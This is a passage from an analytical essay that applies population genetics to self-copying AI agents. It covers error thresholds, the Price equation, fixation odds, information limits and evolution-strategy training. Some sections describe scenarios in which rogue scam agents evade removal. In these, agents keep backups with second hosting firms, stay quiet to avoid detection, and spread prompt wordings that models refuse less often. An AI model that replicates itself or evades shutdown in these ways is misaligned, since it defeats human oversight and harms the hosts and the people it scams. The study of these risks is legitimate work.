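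| Instructions in the file | Copies that are intact | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 1.2-fold |
| 25 | 60% | 1.7-fold |
| 50 | 36% | 2.7-fold |
| 100 | 13% | 7.5-fold |
| 200 | 2% | 57-fold |

At this error rate, a version that leaves 10 per cent more copies than its rivals could keep only four instructions intact.

*Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* points out that the simple derivation assumes all altered versions are equally unfit and no error ever reverses itself. Both assumptions overstate the damage errors do to written instructions. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* gives a formula that allows for harmless errors. If half the garbled instructions still worked, the advantage needed for 50 instructions would fall from 2.7-fold to about 1.7-fold. A model may also infer the original wording of a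 garbled rule and restore it. Biologists call such a reversal a back mutation, and *Quasispecies Made Simple* notes that it can preserve the fittest version beyond the threshold.

An agent that duplicates its file avoids the problem because u is then practically zero. This fits the success of the texts that included instructions to copy them word for word. The threshold matters for lineages in which a model restates the instructions each time. In those lineages, a short list of rules will last much better than a long one.

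### Random errors and guided edits

New variants can come from *guided variation* as well as from errors. In guided variation, something that can predict what will work proposes the change. The difference between guided changes and random errors is greatest for program code. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) explains that random changes to single characters create too many possibilities to manage, so programmers who evolve code usually let the computer add or swap whole building blocks.

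*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) described an early alternative. It used a language model trained on the successive changes that programmers make to their code. The model edited programs that built walking robots for a simulated world called Sodarace, which was not part of its original training. The requests were deliberately vague, along the lines of "made changes to the code", and did not mention walking. The model's training made it likely that an edited program would still run, and a selection procedure picked out the robots that moved. Together, the model and the selection procedure produced hundreds of thousands of working examples.

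Guidance can be much more specific. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave the model that edited their texts a score for how well each text had spread. Agents that revise their own files could use similar feedback, such as which copies had run out of money. Guided edits can change many lines at once, whereas random errors in so many places would almost certainly break something. But the model's predictions about which edits will help may be wrong, and agents that all use the same model may keep proposing similar edits. The attractors that Perez and colleagues found give some reason to expect this similarity.

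Whether a guided edit counts as deliberate self-modification depends on who makes it and why. It counts if an agent rewrites its payment rule because it expects to make fewer mistakes. It does not count if the agent shortens its notes because the file is full, or if a separate program edits the agent's files. The case is less clear when an agent leaves its own files alone but gives its copy an improved set. Strictly speaking, the agent has not modified itself, but the next generation has the same changes as if it had.

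An explanation of how a population improved should distinguish the improvement that came from the agents' predictions from the improvement that came from differences in survival. Researchers could compare the edits that agents propose with the edits that spread. If 90 of every 100 proposed edits helped copies pay their rent, the population would improve even if every copy left the same number of descendants. If only ten helped, and a year later nearly every copy carried one of those ten, selection would account for most of the improvement.

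### Learning from one another

A population of copies can also improve through pooled learning. A hundred bookkeeping agents might share one file of notes. When one records that the payment page fails on Sundays, the other 99 can read the note and pay on Saturday. All hundred have improved, although none has left more copies than another. Under selection, the habit would spread only if copies with it survived longer or multiplied faster than those without it. An observer can tell the two processes apart by checking whether the habit passed from parents to new copies or between copies that were already running.

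Pooling notes can stop selection among the agents because it removes heredity. If every agent reads the same notes, a new copy's notes are no closer to its parent's than to any other agent's, so they can't give one lineage an advantage over another. Selection could still act on whatever the agents don't share, such as their weights, and it could act between groups. If two companies kept separate pools of notes, and one company's notes led to more agents running, that company's agents would become a larger share of the total.

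Selection may also act on the notes themselves. If agents choose which notes to copy into their own files, the wordings they copy most often will become more common, whether or not those notes help the agents survive.

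## How selection changes the population

If agents become better at paying their rent, part of the improvement may come from edits to their files and part from the loss of agents that paid late. In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates the two. The equation has no term for genes, so it applies to agents as well as to animals.

### The Price equation

Let z be any trait that a number can describe, such as the percentage of bills an agent pays on time, and let w be the agent's fitness. A bar over a letter means the population average, and Δ means a change. From one generation to the next, the average trait changes by

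Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The first term, Cov(w, z), is selection. It is the covariance of fitness and the trait, and it is positive if agents that pay more bills on time leave more copies, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if there is no such tendency. The second term, E(wΔz), is change during copying. For each parent, Δz is the average trait value of its copies minus its own value. E(wΔz) averages these differences, giving more weight to parents with more copies.

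Suppose two agents pay 60 per cent of their bills on time and two pay 80 per cent, an average of 70. The first two leave one copy each and the others leave three each. Average fitness is 2 and the covariance is 10, so selection adds 5 points. The new average also depends on what happens during copying:

| Case | Selection | Copying | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies are exact | +5 | 0 | 75 |
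| Parents give their copies better instructions, worth 4 points | +5 | +4 | 79 |
| Copies reword their instructions and lose 5 points | +5 | −5 | 70 |
| Every agent leaves two copies, with instructions 5 points better | 0 | +5 | 75 |

An observer who saw only the rise from 70 to 75 couldn't tell the first case from the last. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, makes this point with simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each new singer learns from five earlier ones. In one version, selection favours simplicity because simpler songs attract more learners. In another, selection plays no part, because learners choose their teachers at random, but they forget details. In a third, selection favours complexity because complicated songs attract more learners, but the learners forget so much that songs get simpler anyway. The three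 graphs of average complexity look almost the same.

Frank (2012) stresses in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that the second term covers everything except selection. It therefore includes deliberate edits as well as careless summaries, notes from unrelated agents, and a provider's switch to a better model. To separate evolved improvement from self-modification, researchers would have to record which agent each copy came from, how many copies each agent left, and the trait of every parent and copy. If a copy took its files from two agents, researchers could use the equation to credit each agent with a share of that copy.

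Researchers would also have to measure the trait at the same point in each agent's life, such as at start-up. If they measured parents just before copying and copies at start-up, the calculation would leave out the parents' edits to themselves. And they would need a log of the edits, so they could run the old and new files on the same model and see what each edit contributed.

The second term includes some effect of selection even if editing is the only source of change during copying. Suppose only the two better agents improve their copies, by 4 points. Parents then improve their copies by 2 points on average, but the second term is 3 because those two agents also leave more copies. Strictly, the extra point is a result of selection for good editing.

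Luck, such as the data-centre fire that spared only the C copies, can also distort the selection term. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that using expected instead of actual numbers of offspring removes such accidents from it. Researchers could estimate an agent's expected number by starting a hundred copies from the same files and counting their descendants.

Critics have called the Price equation empty because it only restates a change that has already happened. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that, and that the equation is valuable because it defines selection. The critics are right that it can't forecast anything by itself, since a forecast also needs assumptions about how fitness and copying will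 behave in later generations.

### A variant with a 10 per cent advantage

The simplest forecast assumes two variants, exact copying and a constant advantage. The *selection coefficient*, s, is the proportional advantage of one variant's fitness over the other's. If s = 0.1, the favoured variant leaves 10 per cent more copies per generation, so the ratio of its numbers to the other's grows by a factor of 1.1 each time. If its share starts at p₀, its share p after t generations follows from

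p/(1 − p) = (1 + s)^t × p₀/(1 − p₀).

A variant that starts at 1 per cent of the population has a ratio of 1 to 99 with the rest. If that ratio grows by 10 per cent each generation, the variant reaches half the population when 1.1^t = 99, where t is the number of generations. This takes about 48 generations, and reaching 99 per cent takes about 96.

| Generation | Share of the favoured variant |
|---|---|
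| 0 | 1% |
| 20 | 6% |
| 40 | 31% |
| 48 | 50% |
| 60 | 75% |
| 80 | 95% |
| 96 | 99% |

The variant's advantage stays the same throughout, but its share of the population grows slowly at first. The share rises by only a tenth of a percentage point in the first generation, and by more than two points per generation when the population is most mixed, with the variant making up about half of it. Someone who checked the population after 20 generations might therefore easily dismiss the variant.

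The time needed depends heavily on s. A 1 per cent advantage would take about 460 generations to bring the variant from 1 per cent to half of the population, whereas a variant that left twice as many copies would need fewer than seven. The calendar time also depends on whether a generation lasts days or weeks. The formula doesn't include the total number of copies, so a variant can take over a shrinking population.

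### When most success is luck

Animal breeders use a simpler equation to predict how a trait will respond to selection:

R = h²S.

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is how far the average of the next generation's parents exceeds the whole population's average, and R is how far their offspring's average exceeds it. The *heritability*, h², is the fraction of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit. The breeder's equation is a special case of the Price equation and assumes that nothing else changes the average between generations.

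Suppose a company scores its bookkeeping agents on their monthly profit. The average score is 50, and the company keeps and copies a group that averages 60, so S is 10 points. Most of that success came from clients who happened to pay early, and only 5 per cent of the variation in scores comes from differences in the agents' files, so h² is 0.05. The new copies have their parents' files but not their clients, so they keep only half a point of the advantage and average 50.5.

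A longer trial would reduce the effect of luck on the scores. If each month's luck were independent of the last, scores averaged over twelve months would have a heritability of about 0.39. But the company could then select only once a year instead of every month.

The files can strongly affect what agents do even when heritability is low. If every agent had the same excellent instructions, those instructions might account for nearly all of the profit, but the heritability of profit would be zero because the agents would have no inherited differences. Heritability would rise again if some agents wrote down useful lessons and passed them on.

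### How new variants disappear

The forecast of 48 generations also assumes that the favoured variant survives the first few. If it starts at 1 per cent of a population of 10,000 agents, it has a hundred copies, and chance is very unlikely to wipe them all out. But a new variant usually begins as one copy, which a single overdue bill or failed server can eliminate.

In *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, Charlesworth (2022) describes how Ronald Fisher analysed the risk that a useful new variant is lost by chance. If carriers of the variant leave 1.1 successors on average, but the number varies at random, a third of them leave none. The successors of the rest face the same risk. J. B. S. Haldane later showed that the chance of escaping early loss is roughly 2s when s, the variant's advantage, is small. For a variant with a 10 per cent advantage (s = 0.1), that is about 20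 per cent, and an exact calculation gives 18, so the variant dies out about four times in five. Because chance affects which useful variants get established, separate populations under the same pressure may adapt in different ways, which Charlesworth illustrates with human resistance to malaria.

The rule of 2s assumes that copies don't differ too much in how many successors they leave. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version, which divides 2s by the variance in that number. The variance is about 1 in Fisher's case, but it may be much higher for software. If people copied one agent in a hundred a hundred times and ignored the rest, the variance would be 99, and a new variant with a 10 per cent advantage would have only about a 0.2 per cent chance of taking over the population. An agent that made two copies on a regular schedule would have a much better chance.

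Drift continues to matter in small populations even after a variant has survived its first generations. In a population of constant size N, a variant with no advantage has a chance of 1/N of eventually replacing all the others, since any one copy is as likely as another to become the ancestor of them all. For a variant with advantage s, a standard formula gives

(1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−2Ns)).

The following chances are for a single new copy.

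| Population size | N × s | 1% fitter | No difference | 1% less fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 6.0% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 0.01% | Practically zero |

Among 20 agents, a slightly harmful change is nearly as likely to take over as a slightly helpful one. Selection becomes reliable only when N × s, the population size times the change's effect on fitness, is well above one. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* explains that selection therefore stops reducing copying errors once the remaining benefit is too small for the size of the population.

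The number of agents running may be a misleading estimate of N. If a company runs 10,000 agents but restarts them all each month from the files of 20, chance has nearly as much influence as it would in a population of 20. Small differences in wording would then spread or disappear largely by chance, while a large advantage, such as paying the rent when most others forgot, could still spread.

### What helps agents last and spread

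Several quite different traits can help an agent that copies itself in an open environment.

Persistence is the most obvious trait that selection favours, but an agent can leave many descendants without lasting long. Suppose that each month, agents of one kind have a 95 per cent chance of surviving and start an average of 0.1 new copies each. Their numbers grow by 5 per cent a month. Agents of another kind have only a 50 per cent chance of surviving but start 0.6 copies each, so their numbers grow by 10 per cent a month. The second kind gradually outnumbers the first, although most of its agents last less than two months.

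An agent's income pays for both survival and copying, and its files may affect how it divides the money. An agent with £1,000 could give it all to one copy or give £10 each to a hundred. If a copy needs £8 before its first client pays, the hundred copies have a much better chance than the single copy of producing many descendants, but if a copy needs £50, all hundred fail. Where copying is easy and early costs are low, selection would probably favour agents that make many poorly funded copies.

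Greater capability helps an agent spread only if it adds more to the agent's income than to its costs. Suppose an agent with a strong model earns £60 a month and spends £50, leaving £10, while one with a weak model earns £25 and spends £5, leaving £20. If a new copy costs £20 to set up, the number of weak agents doubles every month and the number of strong agents doubles every two months. After six months, one weak agent has become 64 and one strong agent has become 8, even though the strong agent does more valuable work.

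The result could easily reverse. If hosting firms introduced an identity check that only the strong model could pass, the weak agents would lose their servers. Simple jobs might also run out as the weak agents multiplied, leaving only work that they couldn't do. Even then, selection would favour a stronger model only up to the point where further improvement cost more than it earned. An agent that could tell which jobs needed the strong model, and used the cheaper, weak one for the rest, might do better than agents that always used one or the other.

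People affect these results because they choose which agents to use, pay and copy. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that, at least early on, people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. They might also stop investing in AIs that shirk. Cowen complained that Hendrycks had predicted a dangerous outcome without formally modeling such choices. Harris's later model includes them, and deception can still be advantageous in it.

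An agent that people neither want nor pay for lasts longer if nobody notices it. A scam agent that sends a million messages a day may earn more at first than one that sends a hundred, but it also draws complaints, and its host may shut it down within a week. The quieter agent looks much like any small business customer. Hosts remove the conspicuous agents first, so a quiet one can survive without intending to hide. Even digital organisms that can't plan have evolved ways to evade a test.

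### Spiegelman's shrinking RNA

In Spiegelman's best-known test-tube experiment, selection for fast copying removed most of the original functions of the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. Inside a bacterium, this RNA has to carry the instructions for making new viruses, including their protein coat and part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, supplied the enzyme themselves, so the RNA only had to multiply.

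After 20 minutes, the researchers moved a small sample of the RNA mixture to a fresh tube, let the copying continue, and repeated this 74 times. They gradually shortened the interval to 5 minutes, so that molecules that finished copying early had the best chance of reaching the next tube. After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could infect bacteria. By the 74th transfer, the molecules had lost 83 per cent of their original length. The mixture made RNA 2.6 times as fast as before, and because each molecule was much shorter, the number of new molecules rose 15-fold.

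Selection removed the parts of the RNA that the virus needed only inside a bacterium and kept those needed for copying. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the RNA had lost all three genes but kept the sequence by which the enzyme recognises it. Mills and colleagues noted that random fragments of the virus's RNA couldn't complete the copying process.

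Agents that rent a model resemble the RNA in the tube, because somebody else supplies the most complicated part. Instructions for careful bookkeeping could disappear from their files if clients never checked the accounts. These agents would be under less pressure to shrink than the RNA, though, because their instruction files are already so small that removing half the text would hardly speed up copying. A shorter file could still save money each time the model read it. Agents that copy their own weights would gain more from shrinking, since a smaller model is quicker to move and fits on more machines.

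The RNA could lose its genes and still be copied only because the experimenters kept adding enzyme. In *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, the host RNA has to supply the enzyme by carrying the gene for it, while parasites without a working gene rely on the hosts' enzyme. Agents, too, are most likely to keep an ability if they need it to survive and can't get it from others.

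### When removal is incomplete

Spiegelman's RNA could also become resistant to chemicals that slowed its copying. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that, after 25 transfers with a little ethidium bromide present, the RNA had acquired three small mutations and copied better than the original did. An attempt to remove unwanted agents could similarly select for resistance to removal if it missed some of them.

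Suppose 10,000 scam agents are running, and 100 of them have instructions to keep a backup with a second hosting firm. A clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary agents but only half of those with backups. This leaves 99 ordinary agents and 50 with backups, so the share with backups has risen from 1 per cent to about a third. A second clean-up leaves about one ordinary agent and 25 with backups. If these 26 grew back to 10,000 in the same proportions, the same clean-up would leave nearly half of them running, compared with 149 after the first.

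Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way. A drug kills the susceptible bacteria, and any resistant ones survive and multiply in the space left behind. The comparison doesn't support a general rule that hosts should leave unwanted agents alone unless they can remove every one.

Agents that survive a clean-up are harder to remove only if they survived because of something they can pass on. If the clean-up missed a random 1 per cent because one hosting firm was closed for a holiday, those agents would be no more resistant than the rest. In the breeder's equation, their advantage would have a heritability of zero.

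Resistance can also be expensive. An agent that pays for a second server has less money for copies, so agents with backups would tend to become less common if nobody tried to remove them. *Surviving environmental change* models a population that suddenly begins to shrink and a variant that can withstand the new conditions but was at a disadvantage before. In this model, a larger population can sometimes be more likely to go extinct, probably because selection is more effective in a large population and removes the variant before conditions change.

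Steady pressure may eliminate a population even if no single clean-up removes every copy. *Evolutionary Invasion and Escape in the Presence of Deleterious Mutations* shows that a strain unable to sustain its numbers will die out unless a fitter mutant appears in time. If 100 agents and their descendants left an average of 0.8 successors each, they would produce about 400 more copies before the lineage ended. At 0.98 successors each, they would produce about 4,900, giving a resistant variant about twelve times as many opportunities to arise. Weak pressure that barely reduces the population is therefore more dangerous in this respect than sustained strong pressure.

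In other ways agents could be harder to control than bacteria. An agent that loses its server can work out why, write new instructions and share them with other agents. But hosts and model providers can read the files of the agents they catch and use what they learn to change their methods. They can also combine methods, as doctors combine drugs. If a search for suspicious payments and a search for suspicious network traffic each missed one agent in 100, and the misses were unrelated, only one agent in 10,000 would escape both.

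## How fast selection could improve the population

An agent can copy itself in under an hour, whereas many of the animals and plants that gave evolution its reputation for slowness take years to reproduce. But selection isn't necessarily as fast as copying, and for some traits faster copying makes no difference. A sceptic could reasonably argue that hosting firms and model providers would deal with a troublesome population long before selection had improved it much.

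### Copying time and generation time

A variant with a 10 per cent advantage needs about 48 generations to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half of it. The time this takes depends on how long a generation lasts.

| Length of a generation | Time for 48 generations |
|---|---|
| One hour | 2 days |
| One day | 7 weeks |
| One week | 11 months |
| One month | 4 years |

Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes per copy, which suggests the first row applies. But an hour is far too short for traits that affect rent, income or detection, because variants have to live long enough for the difference between them to matter. Suppose the bookkeeping agents copied themselves every hour but paid rent once a month. They could go through 720 generations before the first bill, and until then the copies with the line about rent would leave no more descendants than the copies without it.

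Detection works in a similar way. Suppose two kinds of scam agent copy themselves equally fast, and each month hosts shut down 10 per cent of the noisy kind and 5 per cent of the quiet kind. The ratio of quiet agents to noisy ones then grows by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, a month. Copying multiplies both kinds equally, so the pace of this change depends only on how fast hosts shut down each kind. The quiet kind would need about seven years to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half, whether the agents copied themselves hourly or monthly. If hosts instead caught half the noisy agents and a quarter of the quiet ones each week, the same change would take 11 weeks.

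Fast copying speeds up selection for traits that act during copying. If models refuse one wording of a prompt less often than another, that wording becomes more common with each attempt. At one attempt an hour, the forecast of two days is about right. A population that copies itself quickly would therefore probably get better at copying before it got better at earning money or hiding.

Slow hardware lengthens even the shortest generation. Anthropic's models took 28 to 150 hours to get running on household devices, and at that pace 48 generations would last between eight weeks and ten months.

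### The supply of useful variants

The forecast of 48 generations assumes that a useful variant has already arisen and makes up 1 per cent of the population. In a population of 10,000 where one new copy in 1,000 has a heritable change that gives it a 10 per cent advantage, ten such variants arise per generation. Each has about an 18 per cent chance of escaping early loss, so on average fewer than two of the ten get established. If people copied only one agent in a hundred, as in the earlier example, that chance would fall to 0.2 per cent, and a useful variant would get established only about once in 50 generations.

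A variant that begins as one copy among 10,000 would then take about 97 generations to reach half the population, twice as long as one that begins at 1 per cent. Among a million copies, it would take about 145. A population a hundred times larger therefore produces a hundred times as many variants, but each takes only about 50 per cent longer to spread.

Nobody knows how large a population of self-copying agents might become. In the "Rogue Replication" version of *AI 2027*, a fictional timeline of AI development, the first such agents appear in mid-2026, multiply to about 100,000 by November, and reach about a million in early 2027. Anthropic's estimate of about 133,000 copies for a network of hijacked household devices is close to the lower figure. Under the same assumptions as before, these population sizes would give the following supply.

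| Copies | Useful variants per generation | Variants that escape early loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | One in about 55 generations |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.8 per generation |
| 100,000 | 100 | 18 per generation |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 180 per generation |

The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and it would depend on what produces the changes. It would probably be much lower for random changes to program code and much higher for edits by a capable model. Researchers have measured random changes to a model's weights, and the results are surprisingly favourable.

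In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added a small random number to every weight of a trained model and tested the result on mathematical problems. They did this 1,000 times for each of several Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Improved versions of the small models were very rare, but the share of altered versions that beat the original by a given margin rose steadily with model size. In one experiment, they made 5,000 altered versions of a model, kept the best, and had them vote on each answer. Across models of up to 8 billion weights, the votes of 50 versions mostly matched or beat standard training methods, though part of the gain came from putting answers in the expected format.

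Gan and Isola tested 500 altered versions on seven tasks, including programming and chemistry, and found that the versions that did best on one task tended to do worse on others. A population that evolved in this way to find cheap servers might lose some of its skill at bookkeeping.

Many apparent improvements are also due to luck. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a smaller search, with 300 altered versions of each of 18 models. For each model, the researchers kept the 20 versions that scored best on one set of school mathematics problems and tested them again on a separate set. On average, only about a fifth of the 20 were still better than the original, and for six models none were. Selection based only on the first scores would therefore have mostly copied versions with no useful improvement.

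A self-copying agent would get these variants only if it or its owner deliberately added the random numbers. Most agents that copy themselves in the near future are likely to rent their models anyway.

### Useful variants get in each other's way

If nearly two variants get established per generation and each needs about 97 generations to reach half the population, well over a hundred could be spreading at once, but they can't all take over. Suppose one lineage learns to retry failed payments, another finds a cheaper host, and each change raises fitness by 10 per cent. If agents copy only their own files, both lineages displace the ordinary agents, but neither has an advantage over the other. A third lineage, with a change that raises fitness by 5 per cent, would grow at first, then shrink once the average agent had become more than 5 per cent fitter than the original.

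For one agent to have both changes, the lineage that retries payments has to find the cheaper host on its own. If one new copy in 100,000 makes that discovery, a lineage of 10,000 produces it once every ten generations. Most new variants die out early, so one that lasts would take about 55 generations to appear.

Agents that exchange files can combine the two changes without the wait. Biologists call this mixing of material from different parents *recombination*, and most animals do it whenever they reproduce. Instruction files are easy to mix, so competition among useful variants should slow agents' improvement less than it slows that of organisms that reproduce without a partner.

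A company that selects its agents too strictly uses up the variety that further improvement depends on. If it restarted all of them each month from the single most profitable one, it would lose everything the other lineages had discovered. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, note that breeders also face a trade-off between immediate and long-term gains. Beyond some point, stronger selection increases the immediate gain but reduces the long-term gain, because it leaves less variety to select from.

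### Limits on information per generation

Researchers have tried to use *bits* to measure how much selection has achieved, because a count of variants gives a changed greeting the same weight as a whole new method of earning money. One bit answers one yes-or-no question. If half the agents keep a backup and hosts remove every agent that doesn't, selection has supplied one bit. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* extends the idea to two parents with 16 children. If only two of the children can reproduce, selection halves the group three times, so it supplies at most three bits.

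The geneticist Motoo Kimura's *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961) showed that the rate at which a population gains information is proportional to the fitness it loses while better versions of its genes replace older ones. Kimura estimated that higher animals had gained roughly 100 million bits (about 12 megabytes) in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began.

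In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit he first published in 1995. If each pair of parents has N offspring, the useful information in a species can grow in the long run by at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four offspring and three bits for 16. An agent needs no partner, so for agents the equivalent limit is log₂ of the number of copies each one makes, or one bit for two copies and about ten for a thousand. The essay *No Speed Limit For Evolution* objects that selection pressure has no narrow upper bound in theory. That is true, but for each further bit, every agent has to make twice as many copies, nearly all of which must fail.

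At one bit per generation, selection would need 400,000 generations to produce a particular 50 KB instruction file from random data. Even at one generation an hour, that would take 46 years.

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay argued that recombination raises the limit greatly. For a genome of G bits, he put the gain at around √G bits per generation with recombination and up to roughly one bit with mutation alone. Worden's paper is mainly an attack on his model. To apply the model to instruction files, suppose there are 10,000 files, each with 100 yes-or-no settings chosen at random. The average file has 50 good settings, and about two-thirds of the files have between 45 and 55. Deleting the worse half raises the average to about 54. If the survivors then mix their settings, the new files differ from one another nearly as much as the old ones did, so the next deletion adds nearly as much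 again. If the files don't mix, selection can only spread the best file already present, which would have about 69 good settings, and any further improvement requires new changes.

Worden objects that MacKay adds up the good settings, whereas the parts of a living thing have to work together. One faulty enzyme can stop a whole chain of chemical reactions. The objection also applies to some instruction files, but not all. A rule about retrying payments and a rule about answering clients promptly can each help by itself. A rule to pay the rent first and a rule to spend nothing without approval will conflict in the same file. Mixing speeds up selection where rules are independent, but it can break combinations that worked.

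Kimura and Worden also reached much lower limits because they ignored random fluctuations, according to Hledík and colleagues, who proved a more general bound. Under this bound, the information gained per generation can't exceed the population size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies, or twice that if selection acts on two parents of every copy. Selection is most efficient when each position in the genome has only a weak effect on fitness. In one simulation with recombination, a population of only 40 maintained 88 bits in a single trait that depended on 1,000 positions, with each good position raising fitness by just 1 per cent. One bit per generation is still a fair guide for a few strongly selected differences in lineages that don't mix, but it isn't a universal law.

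### What a model adds to its edits

These calculations all concern the information that selection supplies by determining which copies survive. They don't limit how much information the variants themselves introduce. *No Speed Limit For Evolution* similarly criticizes Worden for leaving out cultural inheritance and genetic engineering.

Suppose agents need a particular instruction of 200 characters. Picking it out from all possible strings of letters and spaces takes about 950 bits of information. If a model proposes instructions and one in ten works, selection needs to supply only about 3.3 bits. The rest comes from what the model learned from its training text about how people write instructions and how businesses pay bills.

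Worden allows an exception to his limit that fits agents well. If moles lost their eyes because a single gene had switched off eye development, while all the other genes for eyes stayed intact, a descendant species could regain eyes within a few generations. Similarly, a trained model has many abilities that its current instructions don't use. An edit that tells a bookkeeping agent to use double-entry accounts can activate a complicated skill at once, even though selection didn't build it.

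The limits still matter for facts that the model can't predict, such as which hosting firms tolerate scams, because agents have to discover those by trial. Even then, an agent that can read may get more information from a failure than selection uses. For example, an error message about an expired card shows the agent what to fix, whereas selection depends only on the fact that the agent stopped running.

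### Searching billions of weights

Developers normally train models with *gradients*. For every weight, the training software calculates how much a small increase would raise or lower the model's errors. A model with a billion weights gets a billion separate corrections at each step. Selection uses only one result per variant, so researchers long assumed that it could not search such a large space efficiently.

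In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that selection on random changes could improve a model, at least when the search starts from a trained one. *Evolution strategies* are training methods that use random variation and scores in place of gradients. In each round, the researchers made 30 versions of a model by adding random numbers to all its weights, scored each version, and moved the model towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly. Earlier work used 10,000 or more versions for much smaller models.

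Qiu and colleagues tested their method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by combining given numbers with basic arithmetic. They compared it with GRPO, a standard gradient method that makes a model's better-than-average answers more likely.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
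| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 31.2% | 52.8% | 66.8% |

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did not reproduce this lead in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, which used Qiu's software for evolution strategies and a different version of GRPO. With the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, GRPO solved 56.4 per cent of the puzzles and evolution strategies solved 53.0 per cent. The two methods were also close on most other tests, but with a small Llama model on Countdown, GRPO reached 37.6 per cent and evolution strategies 15.2 per cent. Qiu's comparison probably understates what gradient training can do. The second test also supported the more important finding, that 30 versions are enough to improve a model with over a billion weights.

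Abdi and colleagues also found that evolution strategies damaged older abilities. As training on Countdown continued, the Qwen model's score on a test of everyday reasoning fell by about 10 per cent from its peak, while the GRPO-trained model's score stayed stable. Evolution strategies altered most of the model's weights, and the total change was about a thousand times as large as with GRPO, which left about 95 per cent of the weights practically unchanged.

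*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) credits Qiu and colleagues with overturning the belief that evolution strategies need thousands of versions of a model for fine-tuning. Small populations probably suffice because few of the possible directions of change make much difference to a trained model. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence for this explanation. It would also fit the finding in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) that training a model from scratch without gradients needs large populations.

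A population of self-copying agents would have difficulty matching these results. Evolution strategies use the scores of all 30 versions, including the failures, to produce the next model, whereas in natural selection a failed variant leaves no descendants. Qiu and colleagues also removed the randomness from the models' answers, so any difference in score came from the weights. The survival of bookkeeping agents would depend partly on their clients and on luck. A company would have to follow about 1,500 copies of each of two kinds to tell reliably that one survives 55 per cent of the time and the other 50.

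Each round would also take much longer outside the laboratory. In the tests by Abdi and colleagues, evolution strategies came close to their best Countdown score after about 200 rounds. If it took a week each round to see which agents paid their bills, 200 rounds would take nearly four years.

### The ceiling set by a fixed model

Most agents that copy themselves would not change their weights, so selection could improve only their files and scaffolds. Such improvements can be large and quick, as with the notes that Anthropic's agents left for their successors. But the model's abilities limit these gains, and further edits help less once the files contain the most useful advice.

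The limits of selection are clearest in long tasks. Suppose that setting up a copy takes ten steps and the model completes each one 90 per cent of the time. It will complete all ten about 35 per cent of the time. If selection spreads an instruction that makes one step completely reliable, that figure rises only to 39 per cent. A better model that completes each step 97 per cent of the time succeeds 74 per cent of the time without any new instructions. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's tests, where models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do many of the separate steps of replication but struggled with the whole sequence.

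Even training a model's weights may achieve less than switching to a different model. In Qiu's tests, evolution strategies raised the smallest Qwen model's score on Countdown from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, but the largest scored 31.2 per cent before this training. A newer model can bring a similar gain without being larger. In Palisade's tests of self-copying, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never succeeded, while its successor of the same size, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, succeeded in 13 per cent of runs.

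The success rate of Claude models in the same tests rose from 6 per cent with Opus 4 to 73 per cent with Opus 4.6, counting refusals as failures. If fitness depended only on that rate, selection would need about 26 successive improvements of 10 per cent each to produce the same rise. An agent that rents its model could get most of that rise by changing one line in its settings, provided the new model did not refuse the work.

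When agents switch to a stronger model, their new abilities come from the developer's training. If every agent switched in the same week and all left the same number of copies, the average agent would become more capable even though the selection term in the Price equation was zero. The switch might even make some evolved instructions useless, such as reminders that only the old model needed.

Selection can still affect how quickly a population adopts new models. Agents with instructions in their files to look for a better model every month would gain an advantage each time a developer published one, and those instructions would spread. In the "Rogue Replication" story, agents that run on a leaked model replace most of the earlier ones. Selection would explain why these agents replaced the others, but not why they are more capable.

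## Laboratory evolution of programs, prompts and agents

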